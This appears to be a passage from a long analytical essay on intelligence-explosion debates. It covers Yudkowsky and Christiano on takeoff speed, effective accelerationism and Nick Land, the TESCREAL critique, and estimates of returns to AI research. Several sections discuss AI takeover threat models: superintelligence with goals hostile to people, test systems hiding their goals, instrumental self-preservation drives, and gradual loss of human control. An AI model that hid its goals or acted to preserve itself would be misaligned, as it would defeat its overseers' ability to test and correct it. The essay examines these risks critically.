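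It remains unsettled which side bears the burden of proof. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and then showed only that the arguments against it were inconclusive. Someone could write the same essay with fast takeoff as the default. A similar complaint applies to Thorstad. He gives good reasons not to be confident of an explosion but fewer to be confident that there won't be one, and a government deciding whether to prepare needs to know how likely it is.

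### Does the danger need an explosion?

Thorstad's doubts weaken the case for AI risk only as far as that case depends on explosive growth. Bostrom's 2014 argument depended on it heavily, because a fast takeoff would let one project overpower everyone else. By 2017, Yudkowsky had already begun to make the case less dependent on it. In his reply to Chollet, he called recursive self-improvement only one part of the broader question of how ability grows with resources and effort, and noted that Go programs had improved very fast without anything like a self-improving AI. In 2021 he still expected everyone to die even if AI advanced through many small, foreseeable innovations.

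*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar argument. It argues that companies train AI systems without being able to choose exactly what the systems will want, so a superintelligence would probably want something that leaves no room for people, and could get it. The book presents AI that builds smarter AI as one way machines could far surpass people, but the argument would also apply to a superintelligence that people built step by step.

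Speed still matters to another part of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one real try, because they must test their methods on machines too weak to take over, then rely on them with machines strong enough to do so. In a fast takeoff the two kinds of machine would be very different, so the early tests might be almost useless. If Christiano is right, the last machine people could safely test would be only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one. Methods that worked on the weaker machine would be more likely to work on the dangerous one, unless the weaker machine had been hiding its goals.

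## Effective accelerationism and Land's readers in Silicon Valley, 2022–2026

In 2022, while AI-risk writers were debating how fast a takeoff would be, a few Twitter users began to argue that people should hasten it. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, announced effective accelerationism that May under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. According to Lonsdale in *Ep 76* of the podcast American Optimist, Verdon had led work on quantum computing and AI at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects.

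In a 2026 interview with the podcast Manifold, Verdon says he felt watched at Google and found that limits on what he could say also limited what he could think. He wanted strangers to judge his ideas without knowing his job, and chose a pseudonym that would make them think of Amazon. He met bayeslord and others in live audio discussions on Twitter, and they wrote their first blog post after one of them. Verdon and bayeslord wrote the fuller *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* around the time he founded Extropic, a chip company whose name recalls the Extropians.

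The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible and many of whom worry about AI. Verdon thought this worry dominated every AI laboratory. He also thought social media pushes opinion towards two extremes, so he deliberately took the position furthest from the prevailing one and posted up to a hundred times a day. His tweets are therefore a poor guide to what he believes. He admits the first announcement was partly a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis. He and bayeslord have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare.

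E/acc gained support in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI famous and more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work. E/acc's supporters included the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

### The physics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord start from free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Living things are good at this, and copies of them do more of it, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence does the same on a shorter timescale, by spotting patterns that help an organism get resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, which capitalism steers to those most useful to civilisation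 as a whole. The technocapital singularity is the "asymptotic limit" of this process, the state it keeps approaching. They give no date for it and no rate of growth, and their account requires neither a first ultraintelligent machine nor a fast takeoff.

They take the first step from the physicist Jeremy England, who studies matter that receives a steady supply of energy from outside, as a leaf does from sunlight. England built on a result from the late 1990s that compares a change with its exact reverse:

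P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

P is probability, ΔS is the total entropy that the change produces, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which cancels the units of entropy. If ΔS/k is 10, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. So when a group of molecules absorbs energy, rearranges itself and gives the energy off as heat, it is unlikely to return to its earlier arrangement. England suggested that many such one-way steps could leave matter looking designed to absorb energy from its surroundings, and he called this dissipative adaptation.

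Beff Jezos and bayeslord go further and write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The formula doesn't imply this, because it compares the likelihood of each change with that of its reverse, not with that of the alternatives. Whether a change happens also depends on how easily it can start. Burning a sheet of paper is almost impossible to undo, but a sheet can lie in a drawer for centuries without catching fire. Fast dissipation doesn't particularly favour intelligence either, since a forest fire turns wood into heat far faster than any animal in the forest could.

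Beff Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on another borrowed result, by the statistician Ronald Fisher. He showed that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half the companies in an economy grow by 2% a year and the other half by 8%. The faster half gradually makes up more of the economy, so average growth starts at 5% and rises by about 0.09 percentage points a year. If every company grew by 5%, the average would stay at 5%. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulators who suppress variety also slow progress.

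However, selection alone can only raise the average to 8%. A runaway would need a continual supply of new and better companies, which Fisher's result does not provide. Variety is also much safer when each failure harms only the company that fails. Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, raised a version of this objection with Verdon. He suggested that people who fear AI would accept any amount of variety if the risk to humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because great inventions also come from the unpredictable extremes. He compared accelerationists to investors who take calculated risks and grow rich while cautious people keep their money out of the market. But an investor who accepts a 1% chance of losing everything each year has a 63% chance of ruin within a century, however good the other years are.

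### From a tendency to a reason

Beff Jezos and bayeslord want people to follow the "will of the universe". A commenter on their post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wants her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right that her body would enrich the soil, but he has given no reason to let her die. Likewise, a law of physics might explain why civilisations grow without showing that anyone ought to help them grow.

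Samuel Hammond makes a similar objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), although he shares much of e/acc's outlook. He observes that free energy makes useful work possible, but that what counts as useful depends on who is judging. Machines could rearrange every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal, and the feat would be useless to everyone.

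One of Verdon's two replies is a warning, "accelerate or die". He argues that people who embrace technology will pass on more of their genes and ideas, while those who retreat from it will gradually disappear. This gives anyone who already wants descendants or influence a reason to accelerate, though that wish doesn't come from physics. It is also advice to individuals, and what helps each of them may harm the group, as with the fish farmers in Scott Alexander's essay. If machines eventually outcompete everyone, the people who accelerated will have gained only a little time.

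His other reply is that free energy is a better measure of goodness than happiness. He thinks pain evolved as a rough signal that an organism may die, and pleasure as a sign of the opposite. Both signals can mislead, and he argues that people who maximise pleasure will end up with slot machines and drugs. He would rather measure survival itself, by how much energy a form of life uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. He compares critics who find this inhuman to those who attacked Galileo for denying that the Earth is the centre of the universe. But even if pain evolved as a signal, it could still matter in its own right to whoever feels it, and the fact that physicists can measure a quantity doesn't make it good.

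Verdon doesn't stick to this measure. When Hsu asked what would happen if the people who fear AI got their way, Verdon described a world government that uses a single AI to manipulate everyone's opinions, and said he "would rather die than let that outcome happen". He added that such a society would stagnate and might be destroyed by an asteroid, which would count against it by his measure. But his strongest objection, that it would be "no way to live", is a judgement about what life would be like for the people in it.

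Verdon's measure of progress has a similar problem. He ranks civilisations by the Kardashev scale, which depends only on how much energy they use. Extropic hopes to get 10,000 times as much intelligence from each watt, but that alone would not move humanity up the scale. Verdon counts it as progress because he multiplies energy by intelligence per unit of energy and calls the result, the total intelligence of civilisation, "the ultimate good". This is close to Land's view that intelligence is what matters, which neither thermodynamics nor natural selection supports.

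### How far e/acc follows Land

Verdon describes himself as "Landian" because he believes that capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. He is much more hopeful than Land about what capitalism will do to people.

In the 1990s Land wrote that nothing human would make it out of the near future. Verdon thinks that people who stay exactly as they are will die out, but he sees several ways for human descendants to continue. They might use AI to redesign their genes, or merge with machines through implants. Entirely artificial minds would exist alongside them, and he expects people to try all these paths. He wants humans and AI to live in a symbiosis in which neither is a parasite on the other.

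Beff Jezos and bayeslord also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" superintelligences, which would think without being conscious. They suppose that consciousness appears once a mind becomes large and complex enough, and that conscious minds would outcompete the rest. They offer no evidence for either claim. If they are wrong, their plan to spread consciousness through the galaxy could instead fill it with machines that experience nothing.

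Land and Verdon are both uncertain about whether anyone can steer the process. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, an October 2025 interview for The Spectator, Land says, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." He is less sure of the process in his conversation with Lê, where he calls capitalism an "anomalous breakout" that human societies have mostly managed to contain. He says that China was extraordinarily good at stopping it for centuries, and he worries that a China without rivals would lock it up again. Land compares the problem to one in Calvinism, where God has already settled everything and yet believers must act as though the plan might fail. He finds the plan the stronger side and thinks human choice still needs explaining. The Chinese example weakens his older claim that nobody can stop the process, because if governments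 held it back for centuries, a future government might too.

Verdon holds both views more casually, saying in the same interview that nobody has the power to stop progress and that the world is far more steerable than people think. He uses the Warwick group's word "hyperstition" to argue that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely. For example, he says that AI-risk writers' vivid descriptions of human-level AI persuaded the founders of today's laboratories that it would be an enormously valuable product. DeepMind's history gives this some support. But people also prevent disasters by thinking about them, as aircraft engineers do when they imagine crashes. And if human beliefs can determine whether AI destroys humanity, then the outcome is not already fixed by the laws of thermodynamics.

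Verdon and Land differ most over whether the outcome will be good for people. Verdon promises longer and healthier lives and cheap intelligence for everyone, though he allows for some setbacks. Land told Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress" and that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that don't apply.

Land's position is less attractive but more consistent. If capitalism pursues its own growth, as both men believe, it will serve people only as long as doing so helps it grow. Businesses have needed human workers and customers so far, but an economy of superintelligences might need neither. Hammond asks why such an economy would put human wishes first when accelerationists think even today's economy does not.

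### Andreessen's upward spiral

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He writes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation never ends but "spirals continuously upward" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" (quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project). He wants this to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and keep the spiral going forever. He also lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

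These borrowings are hard to reconcile. Land's process has no conscious driver, and Kurzweil expects the acceleration to lead to a singularity, not to continue forever. The spiral also can't physically continue "forever" if it needs energy. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and if that grew by 3% a year, it would equal the entire output of the sun in a little over a thousand years. A thousand years of growth would still be a great deal, but the manifesto treats a long trend as permanent, and Fortune notes that it leaves out hundreds of years of market crashes.

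Andreessen had already dismissed the danger from AI in an essay that June, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023). He wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" and will not want to kill anyone because it is not alive, and he thought it no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill its owner. In the podcast episode *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he similarly argues that AI is best understood as code, and compares fears about it with the debates over nuclear power.

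Andreessen's point does not answer Omohundro's argument that a chess-playing robot would have reasons to protect itself without being alive. It would be stronger if AI systems never planned beyond their immediate task, but whether they do depends on what companies build.

Land disagrees with Andreessen, his admirer, about this, and was still defending Omohundro's theory of AI drives in podcast remarks reported in The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. Andreessen's argument also concerns only what machines would want, not how quickly they might improve, so someone could accept it and still expect a fast takeoff.

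### Verdon against the overnight takeoff

Verdon says that AI-risk writers expected a human-level AI to improve itself "overnight" because they didn't understand optimisation or the thermodynamic limits on computing. He expects progress to slow for a while, because people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power AI chips. He then expects a new boom, based on computers that directly use physical processes. He builds such computers and admits that he is biased.

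His appeal to thermodynamic limits is hard to reconcile with his business plan. If engineers can get 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt, the limits are at least 13 doublings away, which leaves enough room for an explosion. He also points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts, and guesses that an advanced AI model needs about a megawatt. His point about practical delays is more persuasive. Reactors and new kinds of chip take years to build, which would slow any feedback loop that ran through hardware, but not one that improved only software on existing machines.

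Verdon also calls the singularity a "coordinate singularity", a term from the physics of black holes. In some coordinate systems, the equations break down at the edge of a black hole, although a traveller who falls across it notices nothing unusual. Verdon thinks human-level AI similarly looks like a dramatic break only because people measure intelligence by human standards, and that they will find the transition smooth.

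The analogy suits Christiano's slow takeoff quite well, but it is less reassuring than Verdon intends. As he mentions, the edge of a black hole is also the point of no return, so a traveller who crosses it smoothly still cannot get out. AI-risk writers fear a transition that people likewise cannot reverse, whether or not they notice it at the time.

Verdon sees little danger in today's AI systems themselves. He calls them "stateless", meaning that they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, with little or no interest in their own survival. He allows that this could change, and says elsewhere in the interview that AI systems are starting to persist for longer. He thinks that if they came to value their survival, threats to bomb data centres would provoke a conflict. This concedes quite a lot to Omohundro, since it makes the danger depend on how developers design their systems.

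He does fear a singleton, a single AI that dominates everyone else. He expects one to come from politics rather than from a sudden leap in self-improvement. A government or company would ban its rivals' machines in the name of safety, and people who wanted power would then take control of the AI that was left. He thinks Anthropic is close to building something like this. His remedy is to spread AI widely through open-source models and personal computers, so that no one is far ahead.

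Spreading AI would reduce the risk of one group seizing power, but in Land's theory, competition among many systems makes human beings obsolete. Verdon's remedy therefore works only if he is right about symbiosis.

Verdon has become more moderate about government. He says he once wanted pure decentralisation but now thinks some central control is necessary, provided it is simple and general. He might eventually accept some regulation of AI, but in 2026 he thought it best to have none until people understood the technology better.

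### Accelerationists who take extinction seriously

Hammond says he takes the risk of human extinction seriously because of his affinity with e/acc. If civilisation is a system that grows by capturing energy, he sees no reason why it should keep human beings once something else captures more of it. He suspects that many of e/acc's followers have missed this. They mostly use the label to express a hope that AI will remain a useful tool, though the founders' theory does not imply that it will.

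Hammond expects AI to change society the way water freezes, starting at many separate points and spreading until the whole has changed, rather than through one superintelligence suddenly taking over. The combined effects of many AI systems could pull civilisation into a new order that nobody chose. As precedents, he cites farming, which ended the way of life of most hunter-gatherers, and the printing press, which helped to bring about the Protestant Reformation. His view is close to Christiano's account of a gradual loss of control, though Hammond argues from physics and history rather than from the way developers train AI systems.

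Hammond thinks several futures may be equally consistent with thermodynamics, just as water must freeze below a certain temperature but its crystals can line up in different directions. Some of these futures would be much better for people than others. He thinks people acting together may still have some influence over which one they get, though he admits he does not know how to choose. If he is right, e/acc's physics cannot show that going faster is best, because direction could matter more than speed.

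Others accept the risk and are fairly calm about it. Hammond quotes Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who thinks intelligent machines could displace people from existence rather quickly. Sutton says he is less alarmed than many because he regards the machines as humanity's "mind children", Moravec's phrase. Sutton and Hammond largely agree about what might happen, but they differ over how much would be lost if humanity's successors were not human.

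### Land comes to San Francisco

Land became much better known in 2025. Compact and the Financial Times published long articles about him, according to Spike Art Magazine, and Tablet called him "the most important name in Silicon Valley you've never heard of". A guest on Tucker Carlson's podcast discussed his interest in demons at length. Some of this attention exaggerates his influence. Land told Compact that it was wrong to imagine his old ideas passing into Silicon Valley and taking hold there, and he thought the influence ran "completely the other way".

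Land's readers come from more than one camp. In March 2026 Hsu, who had recently met Land in Shanghai, discussed him with Matt Southey in Manifold's *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*. Southey wrote a doctoral dissertation on Land and works as an editor for an AI safety organisation. Other readers are drawn to Land's politics. The New World's profile describes his "race realism", the belief that ethnic groups differ in their average traits, and reports that such ideas have become commonplace in the technology circles where he is popular.

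VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a party in Land's honour at a San Francisco mansion that reportedly belongs to David Holz, the head of the AI image company Midjourney. Wolf Tivy, who founded the magazine Palladium, hosted the party and allowed no alcohol or drugs. Guests included a co-founder of Sam Altman's Worldcoin and the musician Grimes, who had warned e/acc's founders in 2023 that they were "freaking people out". Land answered questions about Calvinism, simulated worlds and the inevitability of human death.

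Land met the neoreactionary blogger Curtis Yarvin there for the first time. When someone asked them how the movement they had started had changed, Land said he still thought it would be "absolutely fantastic" if the world broke up into a patchwork of tiny competing states, but he didn't think anyone expected this soon. Another guest, the podcaster Justin Murphy, could not understand why the two men were so gloomy when their side had AI, cryptocurrency and political power.

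Land seems a little less gloomy than he was. He told Lê that for years he had thought politics was destroying capitalism, but that large language models had made this despair seem "a bit overstated". The models are better evidence for his forecasts about AI than for his politics, because they arrived without the patchwork of states or the unrestrained markets he had thought capitalism needed.

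## The charge that doomers and accelerationists share one ideology, 2023–2026

Land's readers in Silicon Valley move in the same circles as many people who fear AI, and some critics think AI's enthusiasts and those who fear it believe much the same thing. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the name TESCREAL to seven overlapping ideologies. They argue that this "bundle" drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. Torres wrote alongside leading transhumanists in the early 2010s and later turned against the movement. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres describes doomers and accelerationists as "family members who share most everything else."

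Gebru and Torres set out their case in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym lists the ideologies in rough order of appearance. *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's digest of the paper, places people under each ideology, and the table shows some of them.

| Ideology | Central idea | People |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend human limits | Julian Huxley, More, Bostrom |
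| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit | More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | A singularity is coming, and people should help it along | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Humanity's successors should spread out and remake the universe | Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Thiel |
| Effective altruism | People should calculate how to do the most good | MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom |
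| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord |

Bostrom appears four times and Yudkowsky three times. The funders overlap too. Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

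Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle to eugenics, the project of breeding "better" human beings. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

Gebru and Torres trace the fear of superintelligence to the hope for it. According to Torres in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, people in the bundle expect AGI to bring abundance, immortality and a civilisation among the stars. As AGI seemed to get closer, some of them began to worry that it would kill everyone and destroy that future. Gebru and Torres argue that both the hope and the fear then serve as reasons to build AGI, the hope because AGI promises utopia and the fear because the right people must build it first. Silva restated this argument in *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), writing that the threat of apocalypse "animates their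 quest to develop it first".

The charge combines three claims: that doomers and accelerationists have common origins, that they share premises, and that their ideas have the same effects. Any of these could be true without the others. They are easier to test by looking at the intelligence explosion alone than at seven ideologies at once.

### Common descent

Many doomers and accelerationists did come from the Extropian mailing list, as Torres points out in Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*. But the Extropians inherited the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Good described in 1959, almost thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, goes back further, to John von Neumann, who considered the idea of runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it. Membership of the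 Extropian list is also a poor guide to what anyone thought of the idea, since Yudkowsky and Hanson both belonged and disagreed about it.

The accelerationists' intellectual origins are less clear. Verdon came to the subject from physics. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, but only after Torres had coined the word, and he may have been making fun of it.

The link to eugenics is relevant to how people in these circles think about intelligence. Bostrom once listed among the risks to humanity's future the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children. But Good's argument involves no ranking of human beings and no claim about heredity, and as Chalmers showed, it does not require a single scale of intelligence like IQ. Rejecting eugenics therefore does not settle whether AI can speed up AI research.

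### Common premises

The best-known critique of the charge is Ozy Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan, a rationalist writer, accepts a good part of the charge. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as a belief in elections.

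Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these ideas as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres adds to the confusion in Truthdig by first defining a TESCREAList as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of its parts, which covers far more people. Torres has since written that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare do not count. This clarification is reasonable, but it does not address Brennan's complaint that the label hides real disagreement among the people it does cover.

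Doomers and accelerationists disagree widely about the intelligence explosion. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did. Many AI safety advocates think AI could kill everyone, or else turn the asteroid belt into a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures the sun's energy. Verdon rejects the idea of an overnight takeoff, so neither of the best-known accelerationists expects the sudden explosion that Yudkowsky fears.

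Torres replies that effective altruists and e/acc differ over timing but have the same ultimate goal, a civilisation spread across many galaxies. Torres counts e/acc as part of the bundle, though the acronym has no letter for it. Torres is broadly right about what Yudkowsky and Verdon hope for. But the explosion is a prediction, and people with the same hopes can disagree about what will happen. Someone could want to settle the galaxy and expect it to take a million years. A government with no interest in other galaxies could still prepare for an explosion, as GovAI advises. Timing also matters a great deal if, as Yudkowsky believes, building superintelligence too early would kill everyone.

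Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. Torres worries that longtermist arithmetic could make almost any sacrifice today look worthwhile. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If so, reducing extinction risk by one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 lives on average, more than a hundred million times the present population. Brennan answers that people who work on AI risk think dangerous AI is likely and coming soon, so they are not acting on such tiny odds.

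A 10% chance of an intelligence explosion that killed everyone would mean an expected loss of 800 million people alive today, which is reason enough to worry without counting anyone in the far future. So Brennan is right that the case for concern depends mostly on how likely the event is, but goes too far in writing that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to repopulate the Earth, because there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". That reason comes from a view about what the distant future is worth, which no forecast about AI could supply.

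They also disagree about what counts as extinction. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, argues that many technology leaders expect digital posthumans to replace human beings and regard this as progress. Torres would call it extinction. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is among the most "anti-death" people they have ever met, and that a computer copy with Brennan's memories and personality would still be Brennan. Whether such a copy would be the same person is an old philosophical problem, and showing that someone belongs to a particular movement doesn't resolve it. Torres's description fits Rich Sutton, who is fairly calm about machines displacing humanity, much better than it fits Yudkowsky.

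### Does Land fit?

Land arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion through French philosophy and cybernetics. He read some of the same writers as the Extropians, including Moravec and Drexler, but he did not get the idea from the Extropian mailing list.

Land built his theory on unplanned order, which resembles the "spontaneous order" that Globaia lists among the Extropians' principles. The Extropians meant by this that free individuals and markets should steer the future. Land also shares the AI-risk writers' belief in instrumental drives. But while the Extropians wanted to live forever, Land thought nothing human would survive. He offers no paradise for people to reach or lose, so Gebru and Torres's explanation of the fear as hope gone wrong does not apply to him.

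*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the relationship better, treating accelerationism as overlapping with other futurist ideas while having "its own unique facets". It says accelerationists hope to transform society into some kind of utopia, which fits e/acc and the left-wing branch but not Land. He belongs in the bundle only through readers such as Verdon, who adopted his view of capitalism but expected it to end well.

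Land's case is also evidence against the broader charge. If people can arrive at the idea of an intelligence explosion through French philosophy, as Land did, or through statistics, as Good did, then believing in it doesn't reliably show that someone belongs to the bundle.

### Common effects

The strongest part of the charge is its claim about effects: people who warned about superintelligence helped to create or inspire three companies that are trying to build it. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Summit. Religion News Service reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him "critical in the decision" to start the company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety, and then set up a rival.

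It is harder to say how much difference this made. Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want profits, and argues only that profit is not the full explanation. Microsoft's reported investment of $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Committed believers probably mattered most early on, when few ordinary investors took AGI seriously. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that the term is relatively new and increasingly popular, and that people have good reason to be upset about such a dangerous movement, but neither point addresses the history Lazar said was missing.

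Fear of the intelligence explosion has also led people to oppose the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban research towards superintelligence, and Torres supports a moratorium too, according to Brennan. Nobody has measured whether the warnings have led more people to work on building the technology than they have deterred.

Silva measured a shift in attention by using language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook those on AI ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it central. However, each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not. A paper about racial harm would therefore usually count as ethics, which partly explains why so few safety papers mention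 race. The growth of safety research is still striking, but the study does not show that belief in an intelligence explosion caused it or that the research sped up the building of AGI.

### The comparison with the end times

Torres calls the bundle a secular religion in which AGI takes the place of God. The singularity resembles the Rapture, when Christ carries believers up to heaven, and an AI catastrophe resembles the final judgement. People who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* draws a parallel with Jewish tradition, where the arrival of Gog and Magog brings a final crisis before the messianic age. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists to one between denominations.

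The comparison with religion helps explain why the idea attracts people and why they argue about it so fiercely. Torres, who grew up evangelical, has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". The comparison also gives a reason to be careful with forecasts that promise everything within the forecaster's lifetime. Vinge was wary of beliefs that presented something as both good and inevitable.

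The comparison with religion cannot show that the prediction is false. In 1931 the physicist Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". The resemblance to Genesis made some scientists suspicious, but later observations supported the idea of a hot, dense beginning. Warnings of doom that offer a way to be saved are also easy to find. Brennan quotes Torres as saying that, if technology keeps developing at its present rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of "when rather than if", and as calling for humility and attunement to nature. Torres's warning fits the same pattern and could still be right. *The Great Idolatry* argues that most critics who make the comparison respect religious belief in general, so they need some other reason to think badly of this belief.

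Critics sometimes make this comparison without reading the sources closely. Grba defines the singularity as a "benevolent" merging of people and machines, which describes Kurzweil's hopes but not Vinge's paper, which includes human extinction among the possible outcomes. Grba also objects that software with a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's argument such software seeks power only as a means to its goal.

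The same reasoning applies to the bundle's history. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on aligning AI. A shared premise can be true regardless of who first believed it or why. But its origin affects how much weight to give other people's confidence in it. If ten researchers picked up the idea from the same few websites, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had worked it out independently.

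Many objections to the intelligence explosion don't depend on where the idea came from. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists doubts about the assumed growth, possible shortages of computing power, physical bottlenecks and diminishing returns to self-improvement. In the Extropians' own debate in 1998, More and Hanson had already raised the last two.

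## Measuring whether AI research feeds on itself, 2024–2026

When More and Hanson raised their doubts in 1998, nobody had the data on AI research to settle them. By the mid-2020s AI companies had a decade of records on staff, computing and results, and economists began using them to estimate whether a loop of AI improving AI would speed up or slow down. Most of these studies focus on software. They hold the number of chips fixed, because new chip factories take years to build, and estimate whether better algorithms alone could keep the loop going.

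### A worked case

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a given computer can do. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI systems do all of a company's research and the company buys no more chips, each doubling of efficiency lets it run twice as many of these systems on the same machines. But each doubling also takes more research than the last, because the easier ideas have already been found.

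If r is 1, the research total has to double each time. Twice the workforce can do that in the same time as before, so the pace of progress stays constant. If r is higher, the total has to grow by less than the workforce, and each doubling comes sooner. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Growth in total research needed for each doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
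|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78-fold | 10.7 months | 4 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38-fold | 14.3 months | 57 months | 295 months |

With r at 1.2, software efficiency in the model reaches infinity after about 110 months. With r at 0.8, progress continues, but ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, take almost 25 years. The second doubling's length differs by less than four months between the two cases, so they would be hard to tell apart at first.

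### Estimates of r

Forethought published two estimates of r in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a central value of 1.2, based on progress in computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the worked case, ten doublings would take 30 months if r were 3.6 and nearly 18,000 years if it were 0.4.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these figures with other published ones and adds a new estimate. The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. On Tadepalli's figures, efficiency has recently doubled about every 9 months and the research staff of leading companies about every 9.7 months, which gives an r of 1.07. Ege Erdil and colleagues applied the same idea to computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied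 it to vision and language models. The last column applies each central estimate to the worked case.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 6 years |
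| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 years |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. The central estimates lean slightly towards acceleration, but they depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts people, while Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also count the computing power companies use for experiments. They cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than staff numbers. If experiments grew at that rate and mattered as much as people, Tadepalli's r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9, and the loop would slow down.

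### The compute bottleneck

The worked case assumes that doubling a company's artificial researchers doubles its research output. But researchers also need computing power, or compute, to run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available. This is Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks, applied to AI research.

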